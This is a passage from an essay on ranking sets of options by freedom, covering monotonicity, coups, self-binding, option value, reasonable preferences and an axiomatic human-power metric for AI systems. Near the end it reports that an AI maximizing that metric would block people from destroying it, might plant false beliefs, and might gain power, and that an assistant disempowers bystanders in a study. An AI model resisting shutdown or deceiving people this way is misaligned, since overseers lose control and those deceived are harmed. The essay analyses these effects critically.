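| One: (10, 3) | 195 | 1,540 | 74.0 |
| Eight: (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1) | 204 | 1,302 | 84.0 |
| Two: (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 210 | 1,476 | 83.5 |

The set of two ranks first under the plain version, the single strong option under squaring, and the eight moderate options under the square root. No two sets come in the same order in all three columns, so someone who accepted all three versions of φ and required them to agree could not rank any of these sets above another.

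Fayard and colleagues intend φ to vary because people value freedom differently, and they leave the question of how to find a person's φ to future work. They also admit that requiring v to compare every pair of points is a strong requirement. Their formula shows clearly which judgements go into the ranking, but people still have to make those judgements themselves.

### Where the extra rankings come from

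Defenders of partial rankings reply to Arrow that a complete ranking gets its extra comparisons from the inputs that people dispute. This is exactly true of Arrow's own measure. His comparisons hold under all probabilities only where the effective freedom ranking already makes them, so every comparison his method adds would be reversed under some other probabilities. Foster's count avoids probabilities, but its extra comparisons depend on the list of possible options. Fayard and colleagues' extra comparisons depend on φ and v.

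A middle position between using one set of probabilities and using all of them is to use every set that seems reasonable on the evidence, and to rank a pair only when those sets all agree. Foster compares this to Truman Bewley's model of decisions under uncertainty. If Jill is confident that her chance of preferring technical work lies between 0.45 and 0.7, she can rank the technical course first because it leads throughout that range, but she couldn't do so if her range were 0.3 to 0.7.

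Someone who favours a complete ranking can answer that Jill must still enrol on one of the courses. If she takes the technical course, she acts as if she put the probability at 0.4 or more, even if she never thinks about the number. On this view, weights that Jill refuses to state still affect her decision, but they are harder for anyone to examine.

This goes too far as a claim about what Jill believes. She may have tossed a coin, and we can infer from a single choice only a range of probabilities that would have justified it. The argument is much stronger when there are several decisions. Suppose Jill also has to choose where to live, and the utilities of her job and her home simply add up. A city would give her a utility of 8 if she prefers technical work and 3 if she prefers caring work, while a small town would give her 1 or 6. Choosing the town makes sense only if the probability that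 she prefers technical work is 0.3 or less.

If she picks the technical course and the town, no single probability justifies both choices. Her total is 11 if she prefers technical work and 10 if she prefers caring work. The care course and the city would have given her 12 or 11, one more in either case. Yet neither choice was a mistake under the partial ranking, which left both pairs unranked.

A defender of partial rankings can reply that the same ranking rules out the combination if Jill compares whole packages of course and home. One package is better under both preferences, so she can reject the other without using a probability. But she has to know about the second decision when she makes the first. If she had chosen any single probability strictly between 0 and 1 and kept to it, she could have made the two decisions years apart without ending up with a package that was worse under both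 preferences.

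## The case that more options need not be better

Supporters of partial and complete rankings disagree about how many pairs of option sets to rank, but under nearly all their metrics, adding an option never lowers a set's score. Economists call this monotonicity. If the metric is the number of options, each new option raises the score by one. In Nehring and Puppe's formula, a new option can only add features, and no feature has a negative weight. Foster and Arrow both judge a set by its best option under each preference, and adding an option cannot make the best available one worse.

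If extra options sometimes make people worse off, all of these metrics will be wrong in the same cases. Requiring twenty of them to agree is then no safer than using one, because they were certain to agree.

The usual defence of monotonicity, as given in the course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, is that nobody has to take an extra option, so people who don't want it lose nothing and people who do want it gain. Gerald Dworkin rejected this reasoning in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). The defence works only if the person choosing wants what is good for the people affected and nobody else behaves differently because the option exists, and both conditions often fail.

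### A coup as a new option

Suppose the citizens of a country can vote for any of the futures in plan A: a1, a2, b1 and c1. A new weapon then makes a fifth future possible, d1, in which a few officers take power permanently. The officers could do this at any time, and nobody could stop them.

The weapon raises the number of futures from four to five and the number of kinds from three to four, so the country with the weapon ranks higher on both counts, as it does by set inclusion. Foster's effective freedom ranking makes the two countries tie if no admitted preference puts d1 first, and ranks the country with the weapon higher if the officers' own preference is admitted. No monotone metric ranks the country with the weapon lower.

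Suppose the other citizens value whichever future they vote for at 10 and value d1 at 0. If the chance of a coup is q, their expected value falls from 10 to 10(1 − q), so any chance of a coup leaves them worse off. Arrow's method also uses probabilities, but it scores each outcome by the preference of whoever chose it. Giving the officers' preference a probability of q would therefore raise the score, because the officers would enjoy being in charge.

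A defender could point out that a coup destroys options, and suggest measuring again a year later. Only d1 would be left after a coup, so the expected number of futures is 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, which is below the original four only if q is more than a quarter. The expected number of kinds, 4 − 3q, is below the original three only if q is more than a third. At a one-in-five risk of permanent dictatorship, both counts are still higher with the weapon than without it.

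Another possible repair is to count only options that people have reason to value, which leaves out d1. This alone produces a tie, with four futures either way. But if we also measure a year later, the expected number of futures with the weapon is 4(1 − q), so the weapon ranks lower whenever q is above zero. This sensible answer depends on a judgement that dictatorship is worthless and an estimate of how likely the officers are to act. Few people would dispute that judgement, but some might dispute a filter that also left out, say, every future without religion.

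The metric could also track who holds each option. Dworkin made a related point about John Rawls, whose principle of justice gives everyone the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Rawls answered people who want less liberty by saying that they need not use what they get. *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) summarizes Dworkin's reply that everyone else gets the liberty too, so a person can object to it even if they never use their own. Similarly, a citizen who would never stage a coup still has good reason to object to the officers being able to stage one.

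Suppose we score each group by the number of futures it can secure whatever anyone else does. The weapon cuts the majority's score from four to zero and raises the officers' score from zero to one. If we rank one situation above another only when nobody's score falls, the situation with the weapon no longer ranks above the one without it, but it doesn't rank lower either, because the officers' score has risen.

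The same rule would leave the abolition of slavery unranked, because slave owners lost options. To rank abolition as an improvement, we have to give no weight to the power to own people. That is easy to accept, but a planning law that stops a landowner from building on a meadow where the whole village walks may be harder to rank, because someone has to decide how much the landowner's lost options count against the villagers' walks.

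### Options that change what other people do

An extra option can also hurt someone who chooses perfectly, because other people may respond to it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, the buyer gains little by insisting that he won't go higher. But suppose he makes a public, enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

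The buyer does better by making one of his own options worse. In such bargaining, Schelling wrote, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". But the trick can easily fail. It doesn't work if the seller is unaware of the bet or can pay the third party to cancel it. If the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, there is no sale.

Schelling also mentions time locks on bank vaults and the compulsory secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how they voted is a poor target for bribes and threats. Letting voters waive secrecy would give them an extra option, but an employer could then order them to waive it.

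David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, explains how having an option can harm people even when nobody makes a mistake. A night cashier who can open the safe will sensibly open it at gunpoint, but would have been safer unable to open it, because robbers would have had less reason to come. Similarly, laws against duelling protect people who would otherwise fight to avoid the disgrace of refusing. Velleman thinks some people are morally entitled to help in dying, but worries that giving everyone a legal right to it would make patients feel they had to justify staying alive. He also accepts that some patients would rightly welcome the option, and withholding it would make them worse off.

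A defender of monotonicity can answer his dinner party example by distinguishing refusing an invitation from never having received one. Before I invite you to dinner, you are absent by default. Once I have invited you, you can come or refuse, but you can no longer be absent without refusing. If refusing and being absent uninvited are different outcomes, the invitation has replaced one option with two others, and neither set contains the other. Set inclusion then doesn't rank the two sets, so the example doesn't contradict monotonicity.

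This preserves the axiom by making it apply less often. Almost any offer changes what it means to go without the thing offered, so few real changes would count as purely adding an option. Simply counting options still gives the wrong ranking, because it places two options above one. Someone must also judge which differences matter. Refusing a dinner invitation may be worth distinguishing from never receiving one, but the same distinction probably doesn't matter for a leaflet offered in the street.

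### Options that a later self would take

A person can also have reason not to leave a choice to their future self. In Schelling (1982), *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, a traveller doesn't want to watch a late film tonight but knows that he will want to later, so he asks for a hotel room without a television. He would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

Suppose that in the morning he values an evening of reading at 10 and an evening of television at 0, and that by evening these values have swapped. Under the morning preference, the best option is worth 10 in either room. Under the evening preference, it is worth 10 in the room with a television and 0 in the room without one. The effective freedom ranking therefore puts the room with the television higher. But since he will choose in the evening, he will watch television in that room, which is worth 0 under his morning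 preference.

We could drop the evening preference on the grounds that he has no good reason to value the film. The two rooms would then tie, because the television adds nothing to the best option. Filtering out preferences can't rank the room without a television higher, because it only removes the credit for an option and doesn't add a penalty. To rank that room higher, we need to predict what he will choose, or give some options negative weight and abandon monotonicity.

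Schelling distinguishes this from ordinary changes of taste. Someone who books a skiing holiday months ahead wants their later preferences to decide what they do, and so does a teenager who gets a broad education before choosing a career. Keeping options open makes sense for both, whereas the traveller wants to overrule his later preferences.

Deciding which self to support is harder than the hotel example suggests. Schelling begins with a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling first thought the sailors were clearly right, and that in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. He then doubted how much the thanks would prove, since it is easy to choose life over pain when you are not the one about to be burned. He decided he could not weigh the pain against the life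 and was simply taking sides. He raised a similar doubt even about getting up in the morning, noting that he wrote only when awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented".

A defender of optionality can answer that being able to bind oneself is also an option. Schelling agrees that full freedom includes the freedom to reduce one's own choices. A hotel that offers rooms with and without televisions gives a traveller more options in the morning than a hotel with only one kind of room. If he takes a room without a television, he has fewer options in the evening. The arrangement would therefore score higher on a metric applied in the morning than on one applied in the evening, so choosing when to measure also means choosing whether to count the options of the traveller's morning self or his evening self.

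We also cannot always solve the problem by asking people which options they want. Velleman notes that if an invitation would put you in an awkward position, being asked whether you would like one would too.

### Options left to future generations

People who write about the long-term future use a version of the same reasoning to argue for preventing human extinction. Extinction is irreversible, but a surviving civilization could still decide to end itself or not to settle space. So even someone who doubts that the future will be good has a reason to keep civilization going until wiser descendants can decide. Critics call this the option value argument. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the people in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the will to stop it, because if they had both, the future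 would be unlikely to be so terrible.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz develop the objection in more detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, using the example of whether to settle space. To make that choice better than we could, future agents would need more moral and factual understanding than we have, and they would need to be fairly unselfish to give up space for moral reasons. But such agents would probably settle space reasonably well anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than people today. Leaving the decision to future agents therefore does little to prevent that harm.

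Suppose, for example, that stopping is worth 0 and that only careful agents would ever stop because continuing was bad.

| Who is in control | Probability | Value of continuing | Would they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agents, and continuing is good | 0.63 | 10 | No |
| Careful agents, but continuing is bad | 0.07 | −10 | Yes |
| Indifferent agents | 0.20 | −5 | No |
| Malicious agents | 0.10 | −20 | No |

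If nobody could stop, the expected value would be 6.3 − 0.7 − 1 − 2, or 2.6. The option to stop raises it by 0.7, to 3.3, because careful agents use it in the second case. If everyone stopped whenever stopping was better, the option would raise it by 3.7, to 6.3. A metric that only lists options would count the option to stop equally in all four rows.

The future in this example is still worth having on average, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz also conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation. They think future agents will probably value things that we value or are neutral about, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. But they argue that option value adds little to the case for reducing extinction risk.

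Lukas Gloor, whom the forum post quotes at length, agrees that the simple argument fails but thinks option value still matters, because our descendants will know more than we do and even a careful society may discover risks nobody has thought of yet. One commenter complains that the post's title is too broad, since preventing extinction is only one way to keep options open. Another says the argument works best when the person making it will also be the one choosing, since humanity as a whole might want the opposite of what that person wants.

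More knowledge may not help if the wrong person is in control. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a permanent dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart. The paper recommends spreading power widely across the institutions likely to govern advanced AI, so that no single country or company dominates. A metric could account for this by giving more weight to options that many people share.

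Spreading power has risks too, and the same paper describes one. Suppose small terrorist groups can build weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95. If the government lowered the value of the future by only half a per cent, accepting it would be better, at 99.5.

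Optionality could still be one consideration among several, alongside safety and the fair distribution of power. If we add safety to the metrics that must agree, we can no longer rank the two situations, because the officers' weapon scores worse on safety but better on the number of futures. To reject the weapon, we have to say how many extra futures would justify a given risk of a coup, or decide that no number would.

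## Which metrics count as reasonable

Adding safety to the metrics that must agree was enough to leave the officers' weapon unranked, and someone had to decide that safety belonged on the list. Critics think such decisions defeat the purpose of the method, because if people use their values to decide which metrics are reasonable, those values still influence the ranking.

### What one more metric can do

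Much can depend on adding a single metric, as the five invented plans show. Suppose someone who cares most about the a-futures proposes a third metric, which gives each a-future a weight of 3 and every other future a weight of 1.

| Plan | Number of futures | Number of kinds | Third metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |

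The two counts rank E above D, but the third metric ranks D above E, by 3 to 2. Anyone who accepts all three metrics as reasonable has to leave the pair unranked. The other six rankings remain, and the third metric adds no new ones.

Adding the third metric could not have created a new judgement that one plan ranks at least as high as another. Such a judgement requires every metric on the longer list to agree, including the original two, so it must already have held under those two. This is true even of ties, the only case that looks like an exception. Plan E ties on both original metrics with the sixth plan, which leaves open just a1 and b1, so each already ranked at least as high as the other. The third metric gives the sixth plan 4 and E only 2. This removes the judgement that E ranks at least as high as the sixth plan, so the sixth plan now dominates E.

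Any single admitted metric can therefore block a ranking, but none can establish one alone. Someone who doesn't want plan D ranked below E needs only one suitable metric to be admitted, and any metric that gives the a-futures a weight above 2 would do. All such metrics have to be kept out for E to be ranked above D.

We can add many metrics without removing any comparisons between plans. Suppose we add a weighted sum of the number of futures and the number of kinds, with fixed positive weights. If one plan scores at least as high as another on both counts, it also does so on the weighted sum, so their ranking stays the same. This holds however many such sums we add. A more extreme metric could remove a comparison, so arguments about which metrics are reasonable are mainly about the extreme ones.

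The critics are right that deciding which metrics are reasonable requires value judgments, but agreeing on these is easier than agreeing on a single metric. To rank plans by a single metric, people must agree on how much more an a-future is worth than a b-future, whereas to list the reasonable metrics they need to agree only on which weights a reasonable person could hold. Two people who favour weights of 1 and 2, for example, can each accept the other's weight as reasonable. This helps least where the disagreement is worst, since people who are bitterly divided over values often think each other's values unreasonable.

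### Preferences that a reasonable person might hold

One possible rule for admitting metrics starts from the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. Jones and Sugden (1982) judged options by these preferences in *Evaluating choice*, and Pattanaik and Xu (1998) built ranking rules on the same idea in *On Preference and Freedom*. Each preference supplies one metric in Foster's effective freedom ranking, so a rule for admitting preferences also determines which metrics are admitted.

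People adjust what they want to what they can get, so using the chooser's actual preferences would be simpler but can hide the loss of an option. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. Judged by his new preference alone, he has lost nothing, because farming is now his best option with or without the ban.

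Requiring agreement reduces this problem. If we include both Bob's old preference and his new one, having both careers open ranks above having only farming, because it is better under the old preference and no worse under the new one. But the new preference can still prevent other rankings. Being able to become only a doctor is better than being able to become only a farmer under the old preference, but worse under the new one, so the two options are unranked. A government can therefore make its own policies harder to criticize by changing what people want, which is a good reason to exclude adapted preferences.

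Excluding unreasonable preferences requires a definition of a reasonable one, and Costella finds problems with both of the usual types. A substantive definition is based on the preference's content. A preference might qualify because it meets some objective standard, because the person could come to hold it, or because enough people in their society hold it. None of these versions is generally accepted.

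Costella credits Binder with a procedural definition based on the person's own values or identities. One option ranks at least as high as another only if it does so under every one of them, and the definition admits every complete ranking consistent with the result. This is the intersection ordering applied within one person. Costella mentions someone who prefers espresso as an Italian and americano as a scholar. Since these preferences conflict, Binder's definition would admit a preference for either drink.

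This avoids asking an outsider which tastes are sensible, but a person would need to know how the options rank under each of their values, and anyone measuring that person's freedom would need to learn those rankings. Costella thinks both are hard. They are harder still for a civilization's long-run strategies, because the people who will live with the options don't yet exist.

Costella's own solution is to keep Bob's actual preferences and measure how far his options let him express himself by rejecting some of them. An extra option helps with this if he can compare it with his favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and has at least one concern that does not rank it below the favourite. The ban is therefore still a loss for Bob the farmer as long as at least one of his concerns does not rank medicine below farming, because he could have expressed something by rejecting medicine.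 If the ban had made all his concerns rank medicine below farming, the measure would show no loss.

Even people who agree on which preferences are reasonable may disagree about how to use them to compare sets of options. Romero-Medina (1998), in *More on Preference and Freedom*, imagines four fates: life in prison, beheading, hanging and the electric chair. Every reasonable person would choose prison, but reasonable people might rank the other three in any order. Here is how three rules compare prison alone with a free choice among the executions. Romero-Medina attributes the first two to Pattanaik and Xu and proposes the third.

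| What the rule counts | Prison alone | Three executions |
|---|---|---|
| Options that some reasonable person would choose from that set | 1 | 3 |
| Options that some reasonable person would choose from both sets combined | 1 | 0 |
| Options that some reasonable person would choose from everything conceivable | 1 | 0 |

All three rules use the same preferences, but the first ranks a choice of executions above staying alive. Anyone who counts all three as reasonable must leave the two options unranked, and hardly anyone would accept that as the result of careful reasoning. Most people would reject the first rule instead. That seems right, but they would be judging the metric by a comparison they had already made without it.

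Romero-Medina's rule also gives odd results, because unavailable options can affect the score. If every child's first choice for Christmas is the same toy, a shop that has sold out of it offers no freedom under this rule, however many other toys it stocks. In such cases he suggests removing everyone's first choice and counting again, which he admits is a compromise.

He also allows a reasonable person to have any preference that is not "contradictory or illogical", which includes preferring to hang rather than spend a lifetime in prison. Taken literally, this definition makes each of the four fates some reasonable person's first choice. His rule then simply counts the options, so it puts the three executions above prison too.

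### Axioms, and axioms that conflict

People could instead agree on general principles and admit every metric that satisfies them. But a small change in the principles can change the ranking enormously, as the five plans show.

Simple counting is based on three axioms: single options tie, two options beat one, and adding the same option to two sets preserves their order. The third metric violates the first axiom because it gives a1 three times the score of b1. The count of kinds violates the second because it scores a1 and a2 together no higher than a1 alone. It also violates the third because a1 and b1 tie, but adding a2 to both puts the set with b1 ahead. Only the count of futures satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks all ten pairs of plans, with B at the top.

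If we keep the first axiom but replace the other two with the weaker requirement that an extra option never lowers the score, the third metric still fails and both counts pass, but so do many stranger metrics. For any two futures, one such metric gives 1 to every plan containing both and 0 to every other plan. The one for b2 and c2 ranks plan E above plan A, although A has twice as many futures and more kinds. If all of these metrics are admitted, the only rankings that go beyond set inclusion involve a plan with a single future. Only five pairs keep their ranking: A above C, and each of A, B, C and E above D.

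Some list of axioms between these two might admit exactly the metrics that people find sensible, but people would identify that list mainly by checking which metrics it admits.

Some attractive axioms also contradict each other, so no admission rule can require them all. Jones and Sugden found, for example, that ranking all single options as equal conflicts with judging additions by reasonable preferences. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* derives a similar contradiction from conditions that are weaker in some respects, and concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Pattanaik and Xu also found incompatible axioms when they worked with reasonable preferences, as did van Hees when he worked with diversity.

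The second rule in the table above shows how such a conflict can arise. It seems sensible because it ignores options that nobody would take if they could choose from both sets. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a good city flat to either of two cramped ones, but they disagree about which cramped flat is better. Some would rather have a country house than any of the flats, and others would rather have any of the flats than the house.

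- The good flat beats the two cramped flats by 1 to 0, because nobody would choose a cramped one.
- The two cramped flats beat the country house by 2 to 1, because each of the three is somebody's favourite.
- The good flat and the country house tie at 1 each.

So the good flat ranks above the cramped flats, and the cramped flats rank above the house, but the good flat does not rank above the house. Someone who wants consistent rankings has to change the rule. Romero-Medina's version is consistent because it uses the same list of relevant options for every comparison, but this also lets a sold-out toy affect its scores.

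*Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* proves more generally that a ranking based on freedom of choice and supplemented by preferences is transitive only if the person's preferences already favour sets that offer more freedom. Without that assumption, strict rankings can still be transitive, but ties may not be. The paper concludes that freedom can have only instrumental value in a transitive ranking.

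These contradictions matter less for a list of metrics than for a search for the one correct metric, because a list can include metrics that give up different requirements. Walking home and hopping home tie when options are counted, but every reasonable preference ranks walking first, so walking dominates even though the two approaches rest on incompatible axioms. The conflict prevents a ranking only when two metrics rank the options in opposite orders, as they do for prison and the executions.

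### Leaving the choice to public reasoning

Sen would leave questions like these to public discussion. He has argued for this mainly when writing about capabilities, which are people's opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value, such as staying healthy or belonging to a community. Chamberlain (2021), in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being*, argues that because capabilities depend on what people have reason to value, the people a policy may affect must be able to express their values, defend them and influence how capabilities are measured.

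Capabilities also differ in kind, so a measure will rarely rank every pair of situations. Chamberlain argues that an index does not measure capabilities as Sen understands them if it ranks every pair by letting a gain in one capability make up for a loss in another. He adds that such an index can still be a useful rough guide, for example in identifying poverty.

Discussion has an advantage over a fixed list of axioms because people can test a metric against cases and ask its supporters for reasons. Someone who wants to triple the weight of the a-futures would have to explain why. Others may well be persuaded if the a-futures are the ones with free elections, but probably not if they are the ones in which the speaker's own country runs the world.

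The result still depends on how much agreement it takes to admit a metric. Suppose ten people discuss the five plans, and nine accept only the two counts while one insists on including the third metric. If one supporter is enough to admit a metric, E no longer ranks above D, and any determined person can block almost any ranking in the same way. If a metric needs a majority, E ranks above D even though one person thinks D is better. A majority can then produce "unanimous" rankings by rejecting the metrics of everyone who disagrees.

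Some of the people affected can't take part in public reasoning because they have not been born. Others will take part but, like Bob, may sincerely say that they have lost nothing. Even so, the other two rules need something like public reasoning first, since somebody has to decide which people are reasonable and which axioms to adopt. Public reasoning at least makes it obvious that people are choosing between values.

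### A measure of human power for AI systems

Heitzig and Potham's formula for AI systems is a detailed recent attempt to choose a metric by axioms. There are three older alternatives. Reachability measures track which states of the world can still come about, and attainable utility measures track how well an agent could do at a range of goals. Researchers have mostly used these two to limit an AI system's side effects, and both are defined from the system's point of view. The third, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 as "empowerment", is the channel capacity between actions and states, meaning the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next.

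Heitzig and Potham describe their measure of goal attainment as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. In this measure, a person's chance of attaining a goal depends on how that person and others are likely to behave, including their mistakes.

We can see how the four measures differ by applying them to a person who can end the day either inside or outside a room. We set one goal for each outcome and don't discount for delay, so attainable utility is the sum of the person's chances of attaining the two goals.

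| Situation | Reachable outcomes | Attainable utility | Channel capacity | Heitzig and Potham, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has the key | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A guard always puts the person outside | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The guard tosses a coin | 2 | 1 | 0 bits | −1 bit |

Having the key dominates both of the other situations. But the four measures disagree on whether a guard who always does the same thing is better than one who tosses a coin. Reachability ranks the coin-tossing guard higher, Heitzig and Potham's metric ranks the predictable guard higher, and the other two measures rank them equally. The person controls nothing in either case, so the disagreement is about how much predictability is worth to someone without control.

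### Seven axioms and one exponent

Heitzig and Potham prove in four steps that seven axioms lead to their formula, log₂ Σ C^ζ, where ζ is above 1 and C is the discounted chance of attaining a goal.

1. Four axioms say how goals add up. Only the values of C matter, whichever goals they belong to. Power rises continuously with each C. A goal with the same C in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. And a goal with no chance of success changes nothing. Together these mean that power depends on a sum, Σ f(C), for some increasing function f.
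2. The fifth axiom says that moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This requires f to curve upwards.
3. The sixth says that shrinking every C in the same proportion doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher. The only functions that allow this are powers and logarithms. Logarithms and negative powers have no value when C is 0, so f must be a positive power, C^ζ, times a constant. Because f curves upwards, ζ must be above 1.
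4. The seventh covers a life with two unconnected parts, where each overall goal combines one goal from each part. It says that total power is the power in one part plus the power in the other. Since the chances multiply, the two sums also multiply, and the logarithm is what turns a product into a sum. Someone with two certain goals at work and four at home has eight certain combinations, which is 3 bits, or 1 plus 2.

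Taking the logarithm in the last step doesn't change how one person's situations rank, because logarithms preserve order. It does matter when an AI system has to combine several people's scores.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) used the same formula as the 2026 paper but presented much of it as a design choice. They set ζ above 1 to encourage the AI system to reduce uncertainty, and called the choice of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". The 2026 paper derives both from axioms. The proof is valuable because anyone who dislikes the formula can now find out which axiom they would have to reject. But the fifth axiom restates the earlier preference for reliability as a principle, so the formula still depends on a value judgement.

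The first axiom, neutrality, is the easiest to dispute. It makes attaining any one goal as good as attaining any other. When all the goals are certain, the formula just counts them, so Sen's complaint about hopping home also applies. The third axiom rules out valuing diversity. Being sure of a red car adds as much to the sum for someone already sure of a blue car as for someone already sure of a train. The fifth axiom can also conflict with what a person wants. Someone with an even chance at each of two goals gains power by moving to 60% and 40%, even if the goal that became less likely is the one they care about.

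The axioms also don't fix the value of ζ, and some comparisons depend on it. Suppose one person can be certain of two goals, and another has a 0.6 chance at each of four. The sums are 2 and 4 × 0.6^ζ. The second sum is larger at ζ = 1, the edge of the permitted range, where it is 2.4, but smaller at ζ = 2, where it is 1.44. The order switches at about ζ = 1.36, so if we count every ζ above 1 as reasonable, we have to leave the pair unranked.

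If the first person also has a 0.5 chance at a third goal, the disagreement disappears. The sums are now 2 + 0.5^ζ and 4 × 0.6^ζ, and the first is larger for every ζ ≥ 1. When each person's chances are added one at a time from highest to lowest, the first person's running totals are 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, and the second's are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The first person's total is higher at every step, so the sum of f over their chances is larger for any function f that rises and curves upwards. Everyone who accepts the first five axioms must therefore rank the pair the same way, whether or not they accept the sixth. Without the 0.5 chance, the first person's total stays at 2 and the second's passes it at the fourth goal.

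Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. With k possible outcomes, full control scores log₂ k bits, a fixed outcome scores 0, and an equal chance of every outcome scores (1 − ζ) log₂ k. The scores for full control and for an equal chance of every outcome are equally far from zero only if ζ = 2. They also note that this value simplifies the link with channel capacity. These are good reasons if the aim is a tidy formula, but they give no reason to abandon a preference for a 0.6 chance at four goals over certainty of two.

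The same exponent, ζ, would also determine how many options people get to see. This metric allows that adding options can hurt, because people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably a person picks what they want. If β is 2, a person is about seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, and the best menu has about six options at ζ = 2 and thirteen at ζ = 1.5.

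To avoid drawing up a list of goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The number of goals then depends on how finely the AI system's model of the world divides up states. Heitzig and Potham had warned in 2025 that such goals would behave badly when someone refined the model. Suppose the model starts recording the result of a coin toss that affects no one. Each final state splits into two, each half as likely, and at ζ = 2 a person's contribution from those states falls by half, so the person can lose a whole bit. Adding this detail to the model's description of one strategy's future but not another's could reverse their ranking.

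### What the metric would encourage, and for whom

Heitzig and Potham also work out how an AI system would behave if it tried to increase long-term human power on their measure. In most cases, the system would let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without. The system keeps the pause button working, but not the destroy button, as long as the person's chance of pressing pause at each opportunity is below about one in eleven.

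The system might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. If it did research that only it could understand, it might gain more power than the people it was helping.

Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when they increased total human power. But here total human power just means the score on this metric. Someone who objects to being deceived can reasonably conclude that the metric leaves something out, just as the choice of executions was a reason to doubt the first counting rule. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs, which would introduce a value that does not come from the axioms.

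Choosing a metric also means deciding whose options count. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an AI assistant that serves one person in a space shared with others. In their simulated grid worlds, a user and a bystander walk towards randomly placed goals while the assistant moves boxes that can block their way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, measured by how much information the user's actions carried about later states. They compared the bystander's empowerment under this assistant with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

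The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The assistant had nothing to gain from harming the bystander, whose losses were not part of its objective. The rate changed greatly when Yang and colleagues changed the assistant's objective but kept the layouts fixed. More capable assistants did not always do more damage.

A reachability measure could miss much of this. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain reachable even though the bystander can no longer influence whether it comes about, as with the guard who tosses a coin.

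Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system count everyone's power, using the group score −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI). Here I is each person's power in bits, and ξ sets how much weight the score gives to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1, the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 1. If the assistant raises the user to 10 bits and cuts the bystander to 0, the total rises from 4 bits to 10, but the group score falls from 0.68 to about 0.

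The choice of ξ matters as much as the choice of ζ. If everyone starts with one bit and ξ is 3, no gains to seven other people, however large, can make up for taking away one person's only bit. If ξ is 1, no gain to one other person can make up for that loss, but large enough gains to two others can outweigh it. The axioms require only that ξ be above zero.

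## How many comparisons survive when the metrics vary

People could agree on a list of reasonable metrics and still be unable to rank almost any pair of strategies, because the metrics disagree. Arithmetic shows how many pairs could go unranked in principle, but the number in practice depends on how closely the metrics agree. Some of the best measurements of such agreement come from rankings of countries by human development.

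### Random sets of options

Set inclusion is the worst case, since it is all that remains when every metric that never penalizes an extra option is admissible. Suppose there are n options in all, and we fill sets A and B by tossing a coin for each option and each set. An option stops B from containing A only if it lands in A and not in B, which happens a quarter of the time. B therefore contains A with probability (3/4)^n, and A contains B with the same probability. Adding the two counts identical sets twice, and the sets are identical with probability (1/2)^n, so the probability that one set contains the other is

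2(3/4)^n − (1/2)^n.

For two random strategies, the chance that one contains all the other's options is about 44% with five possible options, 11% with ten and 0.6% with twenty. Real strategies are not random, and sometimes one is just another with something added. But most additions require giving something up, and a strategy that gives up one minor option to gain a hundred good ones no longer contains all the original's options.

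Foster finds that two other intersection rankings leave far fewer pairs of sets unranked. He takes five options in a strict order from best to worst. The first ranking puts set A at least as high as set B if A has at least as many options and its best option is at least as good as B's. It leaves about 10% of pairs unranked. The second, which Sen proposed in 1991, also requires A's second-best option to be at least as good as B's second best, and so on through all of B's options. It leaves about 15% unranked. Set inclusion leaves 61% unranked on the same five options.

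For example, suppose A contains the first and fifth options and B contains the second and third. The first ranking puts A higher, because the sets are the same size and A's best option is better than B's. Sen's ranking leaves them unranked, because A's second-best option is worse than B's.

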